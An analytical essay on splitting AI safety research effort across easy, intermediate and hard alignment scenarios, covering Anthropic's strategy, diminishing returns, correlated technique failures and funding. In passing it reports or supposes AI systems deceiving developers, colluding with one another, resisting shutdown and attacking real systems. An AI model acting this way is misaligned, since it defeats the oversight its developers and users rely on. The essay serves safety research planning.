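In its 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic said it didn't know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and that it would prepare for a range of scenarios. In its optimistic scenarios, existing methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In its intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In its pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control systems broadly more capable than themselves, so they should not build them.

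Anthropic wanted its research to produce better ways of making AI systems safe and better ways of telling how safe they are. Both would be useful in every scenario:

| Scenario | Use of better safety methods | Use of better tests | Anthropic's own role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Help developers train useful systems | Show that the systems are safe | Reduce near-term harms, and perhaps advise policymakers on wider social risks |
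| Intermediate | May prevent a catastrophe | Confirm that the remaining risk is low | Identify the dangers and spread safe ways of training |
| Pessimistic | Their failure is a sign that the problem can't be solved | Convince other people of this | Sound the alarm so that institutions stop dangerous development |

Anthropic aimed mainly at the intermediate scenarios because it thought safety research was most likely to make a large difference there. These scenarios vary widely in difficulty. Anthropic expected to make progress on the easier ones by improving methods like Constitutional AI, and saw interpretability as its best hope for the harder ones.

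The statement gave no probabilities. In the online discussion of it, one of the company's researchers said the staff collectively considered the possibilities about equally likely, with very little evidence to favour any of them. The same researcher said the work at the time leaned towards the more optimistic cases, where progress was easiest and a project might plausibly raise the chance of a good outcome from 20 to 30 per cent.

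Anthropic's staff have since learned much more about current models than about which scenario is real. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 as very low but not fully negligible. That rating fits all three scenarios, because a pessimistic scenario may look optimistic until AI systems are very powerful.

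Hubinger made a similar point in November 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He considered that alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, landing on the Moon or settling P versus NP, an open problem in theoretical computer science. He thought most current models were fairly well aligned, but saw little evidence against alignment being as hard as landing on the Moon, because the hard parts hadn't arrived yet. People could still check a model's work by reading it, and developers had done little training on tasks such as running a business over a long period, which would reward a model for gaining money and influence.

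Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, was more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). The company tests its models with automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to make a model misbehave and another model judges the result. Scores improved greatly between May and November 2025, and some simple extra training almost eliminated one serious kind of misconduct. Leike agreed that nobody had solved alignment for superhuman systems, but argued that people needn't solve it themselves if they can build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and trustworthy enough to do it.

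The tests he relied on later missed serious misconduct, as Anthropic learned when its models attacked real systems in 2026. In a post from that September, quoted by Maxwell, Hubinger wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Anthropic's August risk report still rated the risk of AI systems autonomously doing research that ends in catastrophe as low, but with less confidence than before. Leike seems to lean towards the easier half of the intermediate range and Hubinger towards the harder half, so both have reason to keep the 2023 plan.

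### Objections to aiming at the middle

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an intermediate scenario being true, because only that scenario fully justifies its business. By its own account, it must not build very advanced systems in a pessimistic scenario. An optimistic scenario would be good for sales but would give a company devoted to safety less reason to build the most advanced models.

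The amount of money involved makes this more troubling. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one expects to do it more safely than competitors, and whether being paid billions changes the answer. He isn't sure, but he thinks anyone who takes on this task must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had filed an S-1, the document American companies submit before selling shares to the public, by October 2026.

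A company's financial interest is a good reason for outsiders to check its reasoning, though it doesn't show that the company is wrong. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and question framing.

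Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is well suited to problems that are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look "rather grim for everyone" if the problems are well beyond those methods. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) considers the company's strategy deeply flawed but allows that it might be the best one if the risk of misalignment is negligible. Both assessments depend on which scenario is real, and a portfolio of research bets is supposed to reduce that dependence.

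The portfolio fails to do this because it includes building frontier models, the most capable that exist. In 2023 Anthropic defended this by arguing that some problems appear only in such models and some safety methods work only on them. A critic replied in the same discussion that a strategy that makes sense in an optimistic world may be very risky in a pessimistic one. When an ordinary research bet fails, the main loss is the effort spent on it, but building a dangerous system can do harm that no other bet makes up for.

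Suppose, using invented figures, that building frontier models does 2 units of good in the optimistic scenario, 10 units of good in the intermediate one and 30 units of harm in the pessimistic one. If the scenarios are equally likely, the expected value is (2 + 10 − 30)/3 = −6. If the first two remain equally likely, building the models is worthwhile only when the pessimistic scenario has a probability below one in six. Someone who accepts the equal odds of 2023 could therefore support all of Anthropic's safety research and still object to building the models used in it.

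In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. This does not quite reject the pessimistic scenario, because people could still avoid disaster in that scenario by not building the systems. But Anthropic would have to be willing to recognise that it was in that scenario, and then to give up most of its plans.

### How diminishing returns determine the split

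If the last researcher to join a topic achieves as much as the first, everyone should work on the topic with the highest expected value. Splitting effort makes sense only when returns diminish.

Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are roughly logarithmic in a field made up of many different problems, as they are in expectation for a single problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose a field has 20 problems that take one researcher-year each, 20 that take ten and 20 that take a hundred. The three groups take 20, 200 and 2,000 researcher-years to solve. If hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, each successive group brings the same benefit for ten times as much work.

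The argument also holds only if the benefits are reasonably even, with no single discovery worth far more than the next biggest. It doesn't depend much on the order in which people solve the problems. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, researchers work on 100 problems at once, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. Doubling total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 cuts the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, whereas under logarithmic returns the factor would be 2. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. He warns that the rule is least reliable near the beginning and end of a field.

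For two worlds with weights w₁ and w₂, logarithmic returns give

total value = w₁ × ln x₁ + w₂ × ln x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of effort aimed at each. These weights differ slightly from those in the break-even test. Their third factor is how much each doubling of effort achieves, because x already accounts for how many people are working on the problem. The next unit of effort is worth w₁/x₁ in the first world and w₂/x₂ in the second. If one figure is higher, moving some effort there increases the total, so the best split makes them equal. Each world then gets a share of effort proportional to its weight. With weights of 20 and 4, the shares are 83 and 17 per cent.

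Returns may diminish faster or more slowly than this. If the next unit is worth w/x^η, the best share is proportional to w^(1/η), where a higher η means that returns diminish faster:

| η | Kind of returns | Share for the world with weight 20 | Share for the world with weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant | 100% | 0% |
| 0.375 | Slowly diminishing | 99% | 1% |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 83% | 17% |
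| 2 | Quickly diminishing | 69% | 31% |

The second row has a precedent. In 2021 Open Philanthropy used 0.375 to model returns at GiveWell, which recommends charities, although it has tended to treat returns on its own grants as logarithmic. Two people who agree completely about the takeover argument could therefore disagree about whether the lighter world should get 1 or 17 per cent of the effort.

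Nobody has measured η for alignment research. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Greenblatt thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try" and could fall to 7 per cent with international coordination and much more investment in safety. That suggests more effort would still reduce the risk considerably. But his estimate covers politics as well as research, and it assumes a far larger increase in effort than one more project.

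The proportional rule also assigns some effort to every world, however unlikely. In a field of 1,000 people, a world with a thousandth of the total weight would get one person, who might achieve nothing alone. It would be better to leave out worlds whose share is too small to support a working team.

Dividing the field in this way makes robust research much more attractive. Suppose 833 people are working on the heavier world and 167 on the lighter one. The next specialist is worth 20/833 in the first and 4/167 in the second, or about 0.024 in each. A robust project beats either specialist if it is more than half as effective in each world as that world's specialist. If the two worlds had equal numbers of researchers, it would have to be more than 83 per cent as effective. The case for robust work therefore depends partly on whether others have already done the most valuable specialised work.

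### Specialists in a diversified field

One person adds almost nothing to the total effort going into a world, so that person's returns are practically constant. They should therefore work only on the world with the highest ratio of weight to current effort. This means a field can cover several worlds even though each member works on only one.

Suppose 950 of the 1,000 people work on the heavier world and 50 on the lighter one. The next person is worth 20/950 = 0.021 in the heavier world and 4/50 = 0.08 in the lighter one. They should join the smaller group, even though they consider its world less important, unless they would be at least 3.8 times as productive in the larger one.

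This advice fails if everyone follows it at once. If 200 newcomers joined the smaller group, it would have 250 people, and the next person to join would be worth only 0.016, less than in the heavier world. Under the proportional rule, in a field of 1,200 people, 150 of the newcomers would join the smaller group and 50 the larger. Funders and research organisations can help by publishing what they have already decided to support, so that people don't all respond to the same gap.

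Researchers' skills matter as well as how neglected a problem is. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reports that Jacob Tsimerman announced just after receiving the Fields Medal that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman is now setting up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, though he admits that something like a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more good than better theory, especially in the short term. But a mathematician may have little to contribute to a treaty, so it can still make sense for him to work on theory while others work on diplomacy.

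Gowers joined the institute's advisory panel without knowing how worried he should be. He calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Mathematicians might achieve that reduction together, but each additional one would contribute less as more follow Tsimerman's example.

### Bets that fail together

Spreading effort over several methods protects people only if the methods don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are three approaches, any one of which would be enough, and each has an even chance of failing, the best odds that Christiano gave any current one in Patel's interview. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

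0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or 12.5 per cent. If one cause would make all three fail and nothing else would, the chance is 50 per cent, and the second and third approaches add nothing.

The truth is probably between these. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a condition that defeats all three approaches, such as early deception by the systems. Each still fails half the time overall, so each has about a 29 per cent chance of failing when that condition is absent. All three then fail together about 32 per cent of the time. A fourth approach of the same kind lowers this only to about 30 per cent. An approach unaffected by the shared condition lowers it to about 22 per cent, even if it fails 70 per cent of the time. A less reliable method can therefore be a much better addition than a more reliable one if it fails for different reasons.

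Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. They considered seven, including RLHF, debate and AI feedback (the method behind Constitutional AI). The other four are:

- weak-to-strong generalisation, where a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
- representation engineering, which finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty
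- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals
- iterated amplification, where a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, then uses the result to train a stronger system

They then went through seven conditions that might defeat them:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; unclear for debate |
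| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, possibly Scientist AI |
| Systems become deceptive early in training | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, iterated amplification; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task leads to broad misconduct | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
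| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

The three cheapest techniques, RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, share nearly all their weaknesses because they fit into the usual way of training models and rely on feedback. A company that used all three would be less protected than it seemed. Debate and representation engineering are a much better combination, because only dangerous generalisation defeats both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining these two and on how alignment training generalises. They also suggest that publicly funded projects develop Scientist AI, since companies in a race are unlikely to accept its cost.

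These judgements come from reasoning about the techniques, and Dung and Mai call them highly uncertain. Counting shared conditions doesn't show how strongly failures are correlated, because some conditions are far more likely than others. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which may be especially useful additions because they may fail for quite different reasons.

People who accept the takeover argument expect several of the conditions that could make alignment techniques fail together, including deception, extreme capability and dangerous generalisation. The usual techniques might therefore fail separately if alignment is easy but together if the argument is sound. A laboratory that used today's ordinary failures to estimate how independent the techniques are would then be overconfident if the argument is sound, which is when the most is at stake.

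Handing research over to AI systems could create its own shared weakness. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* pointed out that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle error, with no independent group to notice it. Spreading a thousand copies across ten topics could therefore be closer to making one bet than ten. Hubinger supports automating alignment research but wants people to keep working on the hard parts, partly because aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of them.

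### How funders do it

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has long divided its money between competing views. In his 2016 essay "Worldview Diversification", Karnofsky proposed putting substantial resources behind each worldview the organisation found highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of values and beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping poor people today, reducing the suffering of animals or protecting future generations. One reason he gave was diminishing returns. Another was that working in several areas builds knowledge and contacts that would be useful if the organisation changed its mind.

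Dividing effort between worldviews goes further than dividing it between possible worlds. People who share values can compare the good a project would do in each world and add it up. People with different worldviews may disagree about what counts as good, so they have no common unit for adding it up. A funder could treat the AI dispute the same way by giving separate budgets to people who accept the takeover argument and people who don't, and letting each group spend its money as it thinks best.

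Nuño Sempere's 2023 post "A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification" points out that fixed budgets can make a funder trade one cause against another at different rates in different years. Suppose the last million dollars spent on each cause does 10 units of good against takeover and 2 against ordinary harms this year, and 3 and 6 units next year. Moving a million dollars from ordinary harms to takeover this year and a million back next year would gain 7 units against takeover and 4 against ordinary harms. Letting the groups that manage the budgets lend to each other would capture some of this gain, if they can predict their opportunities. Fixed budgets do, however, prevent a single doubtful estimate from taking all the money from one cause.

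The shares still depend on judgement. To improve that judgement, Open Philanthropy set up a team to test the main beliefs behind its priorities. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls a summary of the hypotheses about AI that the team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Any of the four could be wrong, and each error would change the shares differently. For example, if AI is dangerous but arrives slowly, long projects become more valuable.

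Published figures show only part of how the field divides its resources. A 2025 count found about 600 people in technical AI safety and about 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Early that year, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical research in 21 areas and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. In 2026, Kairos, which recruits and trains people for AI safety, announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work.

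These figures sort money and people by topic or organisation, so they don't show how much goes to the case where the takeover argument holds and how much to the case where it fails. Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers suggests an imbalance, with far more on human feedback than on models with planted faults. Training people is a more flexible bet than funding a particular method, because people can move to another topic when the evidence changes. But training takes time, so somebody who expects dangerous systems within a year or two should discount it heavily.

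### Moving effort as evidence arrives

Under the proportional rule, new evidence should change the split gradually. Suppose the weights are again 20 and 4, and new evidence halves the odds that the argument is sound. The ratio of the weights falls from 5 to 2.5, and the first world's share of effort drops from 83 to 71 per cent. A single researcher who considered only the original weights would not switch, since the first world still has the larger weight.

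A growing field can often make such a change without moving anyone. A field of 1,000 people that grows by 21 per cent in a year gains 210 recruits. If 179 of them worked on the lighter world and 31 on the heavier one, the shares would become 71 and 29 per cent. Experienced researchers could stay with the problems they know best. A larger shock, such as clear evidence that a capable system had deceived its developers for months, might justify moving them as well.

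Before cutting a bet, people should ask whether the danger it addresses has been tested yet. In early 2024, Hubinger gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that scaling up pre-training alone, in which a model learns to predict text, would cause catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025 developers had scaled it up a great deal without this happening, and he lowered his estimate to between 1 and 5 per cent. He had given a higher chance, 20 to 25 per cent, to danger from training models on long tasks in the real world. He still considered this the most concerning possibility, because developers had done so little of this training that the lack of observed problems was almost no evidence of safety.

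An approach that looks unnecessary may still be worth a small amount of continued work. Dung and Mai suggest holding some methods in reserve, such as ways of training systems that don't resist being shut down. If resistance to shutdown became a serious problem, developers could change methods without starting from nothing. Keeping a few people who understand a reserve method may be worth more than the method's share of the weights suggests, because replacing them could take years.

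Plans that leave the main shift until the last moment need these preparations most. CA23 believes that Anthropic intends to race to build the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research, but expects that lead to be less than a month. If the field does 2,000 researcher-years of work a year, it does about 170 in a month. AI systems could add much more, but only if people already knew which problems to give them and how to check the answers.
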